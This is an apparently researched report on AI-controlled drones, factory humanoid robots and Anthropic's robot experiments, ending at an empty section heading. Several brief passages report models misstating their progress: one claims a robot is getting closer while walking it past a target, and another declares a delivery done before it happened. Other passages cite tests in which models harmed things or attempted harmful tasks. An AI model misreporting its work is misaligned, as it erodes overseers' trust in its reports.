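The most disputed part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some cases. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* lists exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The proposed rule would make it much easier for drones to avoid other aircraft, because receiving a radio signal is simpler than finding an aircraft by sound or camera. But pilots would have to avoid small drones that are difficult to see from a cockpit. More than half of the original comments were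 about right of way, and the FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to hear more on the subject, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*.

The rule missed the February 1, 2026 deadline set in an order by President Trump, partly because of a government shutdown and the extra comments. The FAA sent its final text to the White House for review on July 10, and the review was still under way in early December, with a legal deadline of December 7. The final text is not public, but a Department of Transportation official said it stays close to the proposal, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

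### The crane in Tolleson

On October 1, 2025, two Prime Air drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote a factual report on each collision, and the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces both.

The drones were Amazon's current model, the MK30, which weighs about 36 kilograms without cargo and carries up to 2.3 kilograms. Amazon's ground crews scanned the surrounding rooftops twice a day for new obstacles. That morning's scan, at about 6:58, found nothing in the way. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was not due until around midday. The top of the crane was about 60 metres above the ground, almost exactly the drones' planned flight height. The first drone hit the crane at 9:49, in calm, clear weather.

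The second drone departed at 9:56, more than seven minutes after the first collision, and followed much the same route, according to flight data in the other NTSB report. At 9:58 it dropped about 44 metres in four seconds and lost contact just beyond the crane. The reports give no probable cause, and they don't explain why the second drone still departed after the first was lost or why neither drone avoided a stationary crane.

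Amazon said its own review found no problem with the drones or their technology, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. The company resumed flights two days after the accident and added "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for cranes and other moving obstructions. Better inspections would have helped here, but they don't explain why two MK30s, which Amazon advertises as able to detect and avoid obstacles, flew into a large one in daylight.

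A smaller obstacle, a fibre-optic cable, caused a crash in Huntington Woods, Michigan, on November 20, 2026. An MK30 had delivered a bottle of shampoo to a backyard and was climbing away when it hit the cable, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage. Amazon says the drone can avoid objects missing from satellite images, such as clotheslines, which are about as hard to see as a cable. The FAA is investigating, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Michael Healander, whose company helps coordinate drone traffic, suggested "more detection on the aircraft itself" in an interview for Javed's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*. Zipline's drones avoid much of this danger by staying high above the cables and lowering only the pod.

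### Why no general-purpose model flies these drones

Zipline's descriptions of its aircraft don't mention using a general-purpose model in flight. The closest equivalent is on the ground, where the company wants engineers who can adapt "foundation-style" vision models to assess delivery sites. A language model could also handle customer questions, where a slow or wrong answer wouldn't affect a flight.

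Weight is the most obvious obstacle to running a large model on a drone. Zipline's technology chief, Keenan Wyrobek, told Scientific American that "every gram you take out is another gram you can deliver". Computing also drains the battery, and hovering already uses a lot of power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would need 500 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone, several times what a Jetson-sized computer holds. Running the model in a data centre would save the weight, but the drone would depend on a connection and keep flying during every delay.

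Certification is a less visible limit. An operator has to convince the regulator that an aircraft will behave safely, then manage every change to it. Even a conventional update can go wrong. In December 2024, two MK30 drones crashed during tests in Oregon because their lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, registered rain as the ground and the drones shut off their propellers more than 60 metres up. Investigators found that a software update had made the sensors more sensitive to rain, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025).

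A neural network is harder to approve than ordinary code because engineers can't check its behaviour line by line against a written requirement. They have to test it on many examples and argue that the examples cover the conditions it will meet in service. This is feasible for a small network with one job, such as finding flat ground. A general-purpose model accepts almost any input and can produce almost any output, so deciding which tests would be sufficient is much harder.

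Zipline promises engineers in its adverts that a new perception feature will enter service about every six weeks, whereas Cliffton says a software update at Boeing takes about three years. The split between drone and pod probably helps make Zipline's pace acceptable. If the pod's network misjudges a backyard, the delivery may land in a swimming pool, but separate computers still control the aircraft 100 metres above.

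## Humanoid robots sorting parts at Mercedes-Benz

Letting a large model control movement is easier with a robot at a workbench than with a drone in flight, because the robot can more safely wait for an answer from a data centre. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot project with such a robot on two working Mercedes-Benz production lines, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid from the Texan company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bulk bins and set them in trays in assembly order, with a reported success rate of 96%. It ran on Gemini Robotics, a family of robot models that Google builds from its general-purpose Gemini models.

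Factories call this job *kitting*. Cars on the same line differ, so one may need brackets that the next one doesn't. A tray with the right parts in the right order saves the assembly workers from searching for them. To fill it, the robot has to recognise the next bracket in a bin where loose parts overlap at different angles, separate it from the others, turn it and place it in the correct slot. Each pick is different, so engineers can't program one movement and repeat it. Camera-guided arms already pick loose parts in some factories, but using a general robot model with a humanoid body for the job is new.

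By March 2025, Mercedes-Benz had already been testing Apptronik's earlier Apollo robot in Kecskemét and Berlin for about a year, according to Heise's *Humanoid robots*. Reuters' *Mercedes-Benz takes stake in robotics maker Apptronik, tests robots in factories* (2025) reported that the robot's tasks included moving components to the line and checking quality, and that Mercedes-Benz had just invested a "low double-digit million-euro sum" in Apptronik. Google is also an investor, according to Verdict's *Apptronik opens robot training hub in Austin, Texas and debuts Apollo 2*. All three companies behind the pilot therefore have a financial interest in its success.

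### A planner and a VLA

Gemini Robotics ER, an embodied reasoning model, tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA, moved the arms and hands, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), by DeepMind's head of robotics, describes how the July versions of these models cooperate. For a tray of brackets, the ER model would work out roughly which bracket comes next and pass the VLA a short instruction. The VLA would turn camera images into arm and finger movements until the bracket was in its slot. The ER model would monitor the step, check whether it had worked, and then either move on or have the VLA try again.

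A photograph taken at the end of a step may show the robot's empty hand without showing whether the bracket went into the slot or onto the floor. Google therefore had ER 2 judge success from video instead, so that it could notice a failure as it happened. In July, the model was only 57.4% accurate on a progress classification test, according to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2*. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that the robot at Mercedes-Benz did correct gaps in its work by itself.

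Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds latency, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Latency only slows kitting, because the parts stay still in their bins, but a lost connection stops the work. A faster controller on the robot presumably keeps it balanced while it waits for a response.

### What the 96% counts

Google did not disclose how it defined success for the 96% figure, including whether it counted brackets or whole trays. It also did not disclose the number of trials, the duration of the task or the pace of the line, 凤凰网 notes.

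If the rate is per bracket, the robot makes an error about once in 25 brackets. For a tray with *n* brackets, and assuming that one error doesn't make another more likely, the chance of a flawless tray is

p(flawless tray) = p(correct bracket)ⁿ

If the 96% is per bracket, a tray of ten would be flawless about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). If it instead refers to whole trays of ten, the rate per bracket is the tenth root of 0.96, about 99.6%, or one error in about 245 brackets. We don't know which definition applies, and the error rate per bracket differs about tenfold between them. Roboticists gave Rivière and Denain a range above 99% for warehouse robots in regular use, which the robot would meet at 99.6% but fall well short of at 96%.

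| Brackets in the tray | Flawless trays at 96% per bracket | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 66% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 44% | 82% | 98% |

Retries could also raise the figure. A robot that grasps a bracket correctly 80% of the time and gets a second try after each failure will succeed 96% of the time, because both tries fail in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. But on a line that finishes one car a minute, with a tray of ten brackets for each car, the robot would have six seconds per bracket, so a second try could use up the time for the next one.

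More trials give a more precise estimate of the success rate. With 48 successes in 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly lie between 87% and 99%, using a standard 95% interval. With 960 successes in 1,000, the range would narrow to about 95% to 97%.

Google also has not published how often, if at all, people helped the robot. It describes the robot as autonomous, so nobody should have been steering its arms, but an employee could still have refilled the bins, freed a jammed bracket or restarted the robot after a fault. The number of such interventions may matter more to a factory than the success rate, because a robot that needs a person beside it saves little labour.

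The remaining 4% could also include very different kinds of failure. A robot that detects it has dropped a bracket can take another, but if it puts the wrong bracket in a slot without detecting the error, an assembly worker has to catch it or the wrong part may end up on a car. Amazon's test of its stowing robot separated attempts that only lost time from defects such as dropped items, and a similar breakdown would be useful here. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said closing the 4% gap would be difficult, UA.News reports.

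### Practice in simulation

Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's general-purpose frontier models, helped to train the robot model. Researchers filmed a real scene, and Argon used the recording to build a *digital twin*, a detailed computer copy of it, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). Argon then generated thousands of simulated trials in this copy. The researchers trained the VLA on these trials and on demonstrations from real robots. Argon also examined videos of failed attempts to help find the causes, and the team tested its improvements in simulation and on physical robots.

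Simulation saves time because a computer can run many trials at once and nobody has to return the brackets to the bin between them. It can also vary the lighting, positions and objects far more than a team of people could. It is less reliable at modelling contact. When two bent pieces of metal hook together, small errors in the simulated friction or shape can make a grasp work in simulation but fail in the factory, which is one reason to keep using real demonstrations as well.

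Some of those demonstrations come from customers. Verdict reports that Apollo 2 robots collect data at Mercedes-Benz and the logistics company GXO through both teleoperation and autonomous work. This makes it harder to treat the pilot as a test in a new setting. If the training data included the same bins and brackets, the 96% result measures how well the robot does a job it has practised on site, and its first-day performance in another plant could be much lower.

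Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved greatly with a few more weeks of training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory, according to Infobae. That would be an improvement on SayCan, which did worse in a real kitchen than in a mock one. But Cardenas gave no figure for the loss, and the single rate for both plants doesn't show whether the robot did equally well in each. Separate rates for Kecskemét and Sindelfingen, alongside the laboratory rate, would better show how much performance fell at each plant.

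### From July to November

Google released the previous generation, Gemini Robotics 2, on July 30, 2026. Its success rates varied widely, even between tasks that look similar. The table combines company-reported results from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* and Labellerr. Apollo 2 is the humanoid, and the Franka Duo is a stationary pair of arms with two-fingered grippers.

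| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |
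| | Sort assorted tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |

A bulb is much easier to unscrew than to screw in because the thread is already engaged, so the robot doesn't have to line up the bulb with the socket first. The SharpaWave hand has five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), which the model has to coordinate while the fingers block part of the camera's view. A two-fingered gripper can do less, but the model has far fewer ways to go wrong with it. Of the July tasks, sorting tools into kits was the closest to the Mercedes-Benz job, and robots with these simpler grippers succeeded at it 78.9% of the time.

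The July robots were also slow. Parada acknowledged that their movement speed needed work, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described them as "slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks".

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the November model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. Google tested it in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, from serving food with tongs to tying a bow on a gift box. Its success rate was 30 to 100% higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on the type of task, and it worked 20 to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so a baseline success rate of 40% would rise to between 52% and 80%.

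Some individual tasks improved more than this. The success rate for closing a toolbox lid rose from 0 to 93%, and the rate for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The mug task's relative gain is almost 160%, so Google's range of 30 to 100% must be for averages over groups of tasks.

In the same comparison, the success rate for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0 to 52%. The zero is odd because Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded 32% of the time on a dustpan task in July. The two tests may have used different equipment or criteria, or the baseline may have been another model, so the gain since July could be anything from modest to very large. The 52% rate is still a better guide to what the model can do without job-specific training than the factory result, which followed weeks of training for one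 job.

### Whole bodies and new bodies

When a standing robot reaches forward, its centre of gravity moves forward too, and the robot falls if that point passes its toes. *Whole-body control* coordinates the arms with the trunk and legs to prevent this. The robot may push its hips back, bend its knees or take a step while its hand keeps reaching. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes the model adjusting the robot's centre of gravity so it can step, squat and bend in cluttered spaces.

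Before July 2026, Google's models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for tasks at a table. In a demonstration of Gemini Robotics 2, Apollo 2 followed an instruction to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin. Apollo 2 picked up objects from a shelf 76.3% of the time, but only 45.7% of the time from the floor, where it has to reach down without losing its balance.

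Kitting requires little moving around if the bins and trays are within reach of one spot. Apptronik also makes Apollo 2 with a wheeled base, which Barry Phillips, its chief commercial officer, says fits current industrial safety standards. If someone cuts the power in an emergency, a wheeled robot stays upright, whereas a two-legged one may fall on someone nearby. Legs are worthwhile when the work involves steps, uneven floors or narrow gaps.

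Another problem is that robot data usually fit only one kind of body. The same grasp requires different motor commands for a two-fingered gripper and a five-fingered hand, and cameras on different robots record it from different angles. Google addresses this with *motion transfer*, which trains one model on several kinds of robot so that it can learn what their movements have in common. The 2025 generation, Gemini Robotics 1.5, already used this method, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that skills learned on one robot carried over to others, including Apollo.

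The smaller Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 uses this method to adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 demonstrations. At a minute each, 200 would take a little over three hours to record. Parada shows the model working on three robots with very different shapes and sensors. This could make it much cheaper to replace one robot with another, such as Apollo 2 with Apptronik's planned Apollo 3. A new robot may still need much more training before it can work on a production line. The model for the Mercedes-Benz task needed weeks of extra training, even though Google had already been using Apollo 2 for months.

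### Figure at BMW and Spirit AI at CATL

Humanoids had already worked in at least two other companies' factories. Figure, whose humanoid sorted packages in an uncut hour of video, put its Figure 02 robots to work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. They placed sheet-metal parts on a welding fixture, with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. In November 2025, Figure reported that the robots had loaded more than 90,000 parts for more than 30,000 cars during an 11-month deployment. Figure's targets were to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift, without human intervention, and to complete each cycle in 84 seconds.

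Figure also reported a total running time of more than 1,250 hours, which works out to an average of about 72 parts loaded an hour. With three parts per car, an 84-second cycle would give about 129 an hour, so the robots probably spent much of their running time waiting, stopped or working below the target pace. The forearm failed most often. Such faults take months to appear, so the length of a deployment is at least as informative as a success rate.

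In December 2025, the Chinese battery maker CATL reported using humanoids from Spirit AI at its plant in Luoyang. The robots plug test connectors into finished battery packs, a job that had exposed workers to high voltages. They use a VLA to adjust their movements when a connector is slightly out of place and to control the force on its flexible cable. CATL said the robots succeed more than 99% of the time and work about as fast as skilled workers.

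CATL's reported rate is in the range that Rivière and Denain's interviewees expect from routine service, while 99% was a target for Figure. According to CATL's data, its robots were also far faster and more accurate than the humanoid in Figure's package-sorting video. Mercedes-Benz's robots remain one stage lower on Rivière and Denain's scale, at pilot deployment. A loose bracket in a full bin is probably harder to pick up than a connector that hangs in a known place, so the comparison doesn't show that Google's models are worse.

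High rates are also easier to reach in narrow jobs. According to UA.News, Parada told reporters that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many tasks. A factory that needs only one movement can often buy a simpler machine, so a humanoid needs to do several jobs to justify its extra cost. None of the three deployments has tested whether one robot can do that. A good trial would give the same robot a second task in the same plant and record how many days of training it needs to work a full shift at 99%.

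## Anthropic's experiments with Claude and a robot dog

Google trains its Gemini Robotics models on recordings of robots at work. Anthropic has made no special effort to train its general-purpose model, Claude, for robotics, but since August 2025 it has run experiments to see what Claude can do with a robot. Several use the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. It costs $16,900 and can inspect construction sites, according to dev.ua's *Anthropic's Claude can now control a robot dog*. The Go2 comes with software that makes it walk, so a program only has to send it a speed and a direction.

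### Eight people and a beach ball

For the first experiment, Project Fetch, Ilie and colleagues recruited eight Anthropic employees who were not robotics experts and assigned them at random to two teams of four. One team could use Claude, whose best version at the time was Opus 4.1. The other had only the internet and its own programming skills. Each team had a day to make a Go2 bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program they wrote, and finally tried to write a program that would find and fetch the ball by itself.

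The organisers split this work into eight tasks. The team with Claude completed seven and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither robot fetched the ball by itself, although the one programmed with Claude could find the ball, walk to it and move it around.

Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and the team without Claude rejected the easiest one because it believed incorrect advice online. It still had no connection by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. One member then spent most of the remaining time getting data from the robot's lidar.

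Once its camera worked, however, the team without Claude wrote its control program and found a way to plot the robot's position faster than the team with Claude. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. Its members mostly worked in parallel, each with their own copy of Claude. One of them had almost solved the plotting task, but the coordinates were flipped. The team switched to another member's method, failed with it, and then went back to fix the error. But the control program from the team with Claude was easier to use because it showed live video instead of occasional still images.

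The experiment had only one team on each side, so it can't separate Claude's effect from differences between the people. The team without Claude lost much of its day to one wrong decision about the connection, which another four people might not have made. The hint shortened that delay, which narrowed the gap between the teams. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so working without it probably disrupted that team more than it would have disrupted programmers who had never relied on it.

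### Opus 4.7 without a team

Before the 2025 experiment, the organisers checked whether Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone. It got stuck trying to connect to the robot. In June 2026, Ilie and colleagues reported a second phase, in which Opus 4.7 did five of the tasks almost by itself. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. The team ran three trials.

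| | Four tasks that both teams completed | All five tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 min | not completed | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 min | 264 min | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 min 35 s | 12 min 7 s | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times faster than the faster human team on the four shared tasks and about 22 times faster on all five. Much of its code worked on the first try. Its times varied little between trials, except that in one it took much longer to detect the ball, probably because it had chosen an outdated detection algorithm.

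These ratios compare the model with beginners, whose times include hours of false starts with an unfamiliar robot. An engineer who had connected a Go2 before would have needed far less time. Still, in less than a year Anthropic's models went from failing at the first step to finishing five tasks in minutes.

Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. Its program got the robot into position behind the ball to knock it back, but controlled the pushes poorly. People steering by hand could control their pushes after some practice. When the ball went off course, they judged how their last push had caused that and adjusted the next one. A program has to make the same corrections from camera images while the ball is still rolling. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the hardware was capable of it.

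A later experiment with an indoor drone had a similar result. In Project Pilot, Anthropic and Andon Labs had AI models write software to find a particular person in an office and follow them. The companies split the job into five parts and compared the models' work on each with a baseline that Andon Labs' staff had built using coding agents. Claude Fable 5 at least matched the baseline on four parts, including detecting and following the person. On the fifth, turning video of the office into a 3D model, the best result was only about 47% of the baseline. When Fable 5's software flew the real drone, errors in the 3D model carried over into navigation, and the drone flew into a wall where the software had placed a doorway.

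The four successes also came from the best of ten simulated runs. Fable 5's average over all its runs reached the baseline on only three parts. The average matters more than the best run for a drone flying indoors, because a bad run can end in a crash.

### Four ways to make a robot walk

Project Fetch tested one way of controlling a robot, by writing a program that sends commands to ready-made walking software. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman and colleagues, July 2026) compared several control interfaces by running twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, through a set of tests called Embody. Most of the tests were simulated and used simple balancing problems, a Go2, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a robot arm.

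Claude Opus 4 had the lowest composite score, 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview the highest, 0.389. The composite converts scores to a common scale and averages them over all bodies and tasks except the navigation tests with a walking policy. Some tasks measure seconds of balance and others the share of completed attempts, so 0.389 does not mean that Mythos Preview succeeded 39% of the time.

At the lowest level, the model sets the motor forces at every step. This was difficult even with the simulation paused between commands. The Go2 has twelve joints, and a small error at one shifts the robot's weight, so the others have to compensate. Opus 4.6 could keep a standing Go2 balanced but couldn't make it stand up from the floor. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did far worse.

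The gap between these models almost disappeared when they wrote a Python program to set the forces. Programs by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to show stable balance, and programs by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did about as well. A test in which the models only set motor forces directly would therefore have ranked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 much too low as robot programmers.

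The programs were fragile, though. When the starting positions included the robot lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand. The models also had several attempts, with a reset after each, and only a few achieved robust balance on the first. On the simple balancing problems, old and new models mostly started at a similar level, but the newer ones improved more after seeing their failures. This is *in-context learning*, in which a model uses examples or past attempts in its input without any change to its weights. It is useful in a simulator, where a fall does no damage, but a real humanoid may break on the first attempt.

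A third option is to train a new policy by *reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network tries out movements in simulation and receives a reward for good ones. The language model defines the reward, designs the network and sets the training schedule, with up to four hours for a legged robot. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best walking-robot policies. On the simple problems, nearly all models did worse this way than with a written program, probably because they had more design decisions to make and had to wait longer to see the effect of each. GPT-5.4 was the exception on a pinball-like game that the researchers invented so that no model could know it from training data. It was the only model that consistently trained a competent player, although it played the game poorly through the other interfaces.

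None of these three approaches got the G1 humanoid to stand up from the floor. The G1 has 29 joints, compared with the Go2's 12, and a much smaller base to balance on. Newer Claude models got better at keeping it balanced once it was upright.

The easiest interface gives the model a finished walking policy. The model sets the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds and receives pictures from a forward-facing camera. Berman and colleagues tested this interface on eleven navigation tasks, such as walking to a table marked with a blue X, getting through a maze, and returning to the start after all the markers had vanished. On a scale from 0 to 100, Mythos Preview scored 54 at its best reasoning setting, and Opus 4.6 scored between 38 and 40.

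Balance was no longer a problem, and most failures came from the models losing track of where the robot was. Adding a line of text with the robot's heading in degrees raised every model's score at every setting. Replacing the forward camera with a view from behind and above the robot helped only some models. It raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points but lowered the score of Opus 4.6 by 3.6 points.

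In one navigation task, the models had to plan the whole route from a map and then walk the robot dog along it without a camera. On an L-shaped hallway, Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after twenty practice runs. The practice had apparently taught them one short sequence of commands rather than how to plan a route.

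### A robot arm, a cursor and a VLA

A stationary arm doesn't need to balance, so the researchers could let the simulation run while the models worked. They used a seven-jointed arm and 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received images of the scene and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but never any object's coordinates. It then chose the robot hand's next movement, which is easier than setting the force at every joint.

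The models' success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Mythos Preview had the highest rate, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. Newer models touched or grasped the right object more often, but this did not reliably predict whether they finished the task. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but completed fewer tasks.

The researchers added a *cursor*, a red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move it to any point and look up which object was there and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%, or from 3 successes in 50 attempts to 16 in 50. The 95% confidence intervals are 2 to 16% without the cursor and 21 to 46% with it, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance.

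The researchers also tried depth maps and images with every object outlined and labelled. These hardly helped, although they contain much the same information as the cursor's output. A language model can apparently make better use of a single distance that it looks up than of a whole image coded by distance. The cursor would probably help less on a real robot. A simulator has the exact position of every object, but a real cursor would depend on a depth camera and an object recogniser, which both make mistakes.

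The researchers then paired the language models with MolmoAct, a VLA that had already learned these 40 tasks. At each step, MolmoAct proposed a movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. This raised success rates far above the 0 to 5.5% of direct control, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Berman and colleagues are inconsistent about how much worse. They write in their summary that the best models closed most of the gap, but in their detailed results they describe every model as substantially worse.

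A supervisor can only help by changing a movement when its own choice is better. Here, MolmoAct was good at the tasks and the language models were very poor at them, so most changes were likely to do harm. Even rare mistakes add up. Suppose that an attempt takes 200 steps, that the supervisor wrongly changes one step in 50, and that one in ten of these changes ruins the attempt. The chance of ruin is then 0.2% per step, and the chance of getting through all the steps is

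p(no ruinous change) = 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 67%

In this example, a VLA that always succeeded alone would fail a third of the time under supervision. This could also explain why Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, did worse as a supervisor on the familiar tasks than Opus 4.5 and 4.6, since it replaced MolmoAct's movements more often.

The balance changes when the task is new to the VLA. The researchers made up three new tasks in similar scenes, and MolmoAct alone completed none of them, so a supervisor could not lower the success rate by stepping in. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 improved on MolmoAct's results, and Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant share of the tasks. The evidence is limited to only 36 trials per model, but it fits the explanation above.

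The older Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often on the new tasks as on the familiar ones, even though the proposals were much worse. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer on the new tasks. They could apparently recognise that MolmoAct was failing, although they often couldn't correct it. That ability could be valuable by itself in a factory, because a supervisor that recognises failure can stop the robot and call a person.

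### Trials on the physical robot

Berman and colleagues also ran a few trials on a real Go2. In one task, the robot started about 7.5 metres from an overturned table marked with a blue X, facing away from it, and the model had to bring the robot within a metre of the table. Most models turned the robot until the table came into view, then walked it towards the table. The most common failure was stopping too early. Older models sometimes walked the robot past the table while reporting that it was getting closer. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, saw the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door, and someone had to stop the robot.

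In another run, the researchers drew a cross in the middle of the camera image to help Opus 4.6 keep the robot on course. The model used the cross to straighten the robot's path along a hallway. It later judged that a rubbish bin was out of the way because the bin appeared to the left of the cross, but the cross marks a single point and the robot's body is much wider. The Go2 walked into the bin, caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

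In an informal test, every model failed to walk one loop around the office corridors using only the camera, a task that is trivial for a person. The researchers tried different models and different *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model with observations and tools and passes on its commands. Some models walked past an opening without turning. Others wrongly judged that they had already entered the next corridor and turned again. After turning too wide or too narrow, a model usually ended up going back the way it had come.

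Like the simulated navigation tasks, the loop requires a model to keep track of its position, but over a longer distance and without markers. Another of the team's experiments suggests that a longer memory of past images would not be enough. In the arm tasks, the researchers deleted all but the first ten and the last six or twelve steps from the models' input. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, so the other models had been making little use of the older steps.

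### Do tests without tools understate a model?

Berman and colleagues conclude that tests of a model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robotic system. Their best evidence is the cursor, which only supplies information. Mythos Preview still had to choose every movement, so the rise from 6% to 32% shows an ability that the test without the cursor missed. The same is true of the heading in degrees. A developer could add either to a robot in an afternoon, so a safety assessment that ignored them would soon underestimate what the robot can do.

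MolmoAct is weaker evidence because it does much of the work itself. To find out what a language model adds, one has to subtract what the controller achieves alone:

contribution of the model = success of the pair − success of the controller alone

On the 40 familiar tasks, the contribution was negative for every model, even though each pair did far better than its language model alone. The pair's success shows what a robot could do, which is useful for judging its risks, for example. But it is a poor measure of the language model if a VLA alone would have done better.

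A model can also fail despite having good tools, as an earlier test on a real robot found. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a wheeled robot with a tray and asked them to deliver butter in an office. The models had a map, a camera and a messaging system, and a navigation program drove the robot to any coordinates they chose. Three people did the same tasks by remote control with the same tools. Each model attempted each task five times.

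| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
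| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

People scored 95%, so the tools were good enough for the job. The models' worst failures had little to do with driving. Grok 4, for example, announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Some successes were accidental. On the way to the kitchen, Opus 4.1 repeatedly picked targets on the far side of walls, and the failed attempts happened to move the robot around the corner.

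The models' ranking is much less certain than the gap between them and the people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average equals 12 successes in 30 attempts, and Opus 4.1's equals 11. The average for Gemini Robotics ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robots, equals 8. Sharrock and colleagues take this as a sign that such training doesn't improve practical intelligence, but a difference of four successes could easily be due to chance.

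Tests without a robot can underestimate a model's capability, and they can also overestimate its safety. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found that recent Claude models nearly always behaved well when they answered text questions about everyday situations. When the same models controlled a simulated robot in those situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and did harm.

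Anthropic is now trying to standardise the interface between AI agents and hardware. It has shared an early version of its Model Hardware Standard with partners and plans to make it open source. The standard lets AI agents operate any device with a programmable interface, such as laboratory instruments and robot arms. The company acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, according to Research & Development World.

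The July results for models without tools are already out of date. In September 2026, the company Robocurve had Claude Fable 5.1 control a pair of real robot arms directly, using only camera images and commands for the arms' positions. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude completed 34 of 80 tasks, or 43%, while the VLA MolmoAct2 completed 6 of 71. The tasks and arms differed from those in July, so the rise from 5.5% to 43% doesn't measure the models' progress. In the September test, the general-purpose Claude did far better than the VLA, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude.

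## GPT-6 Astra as a direct controller of robots

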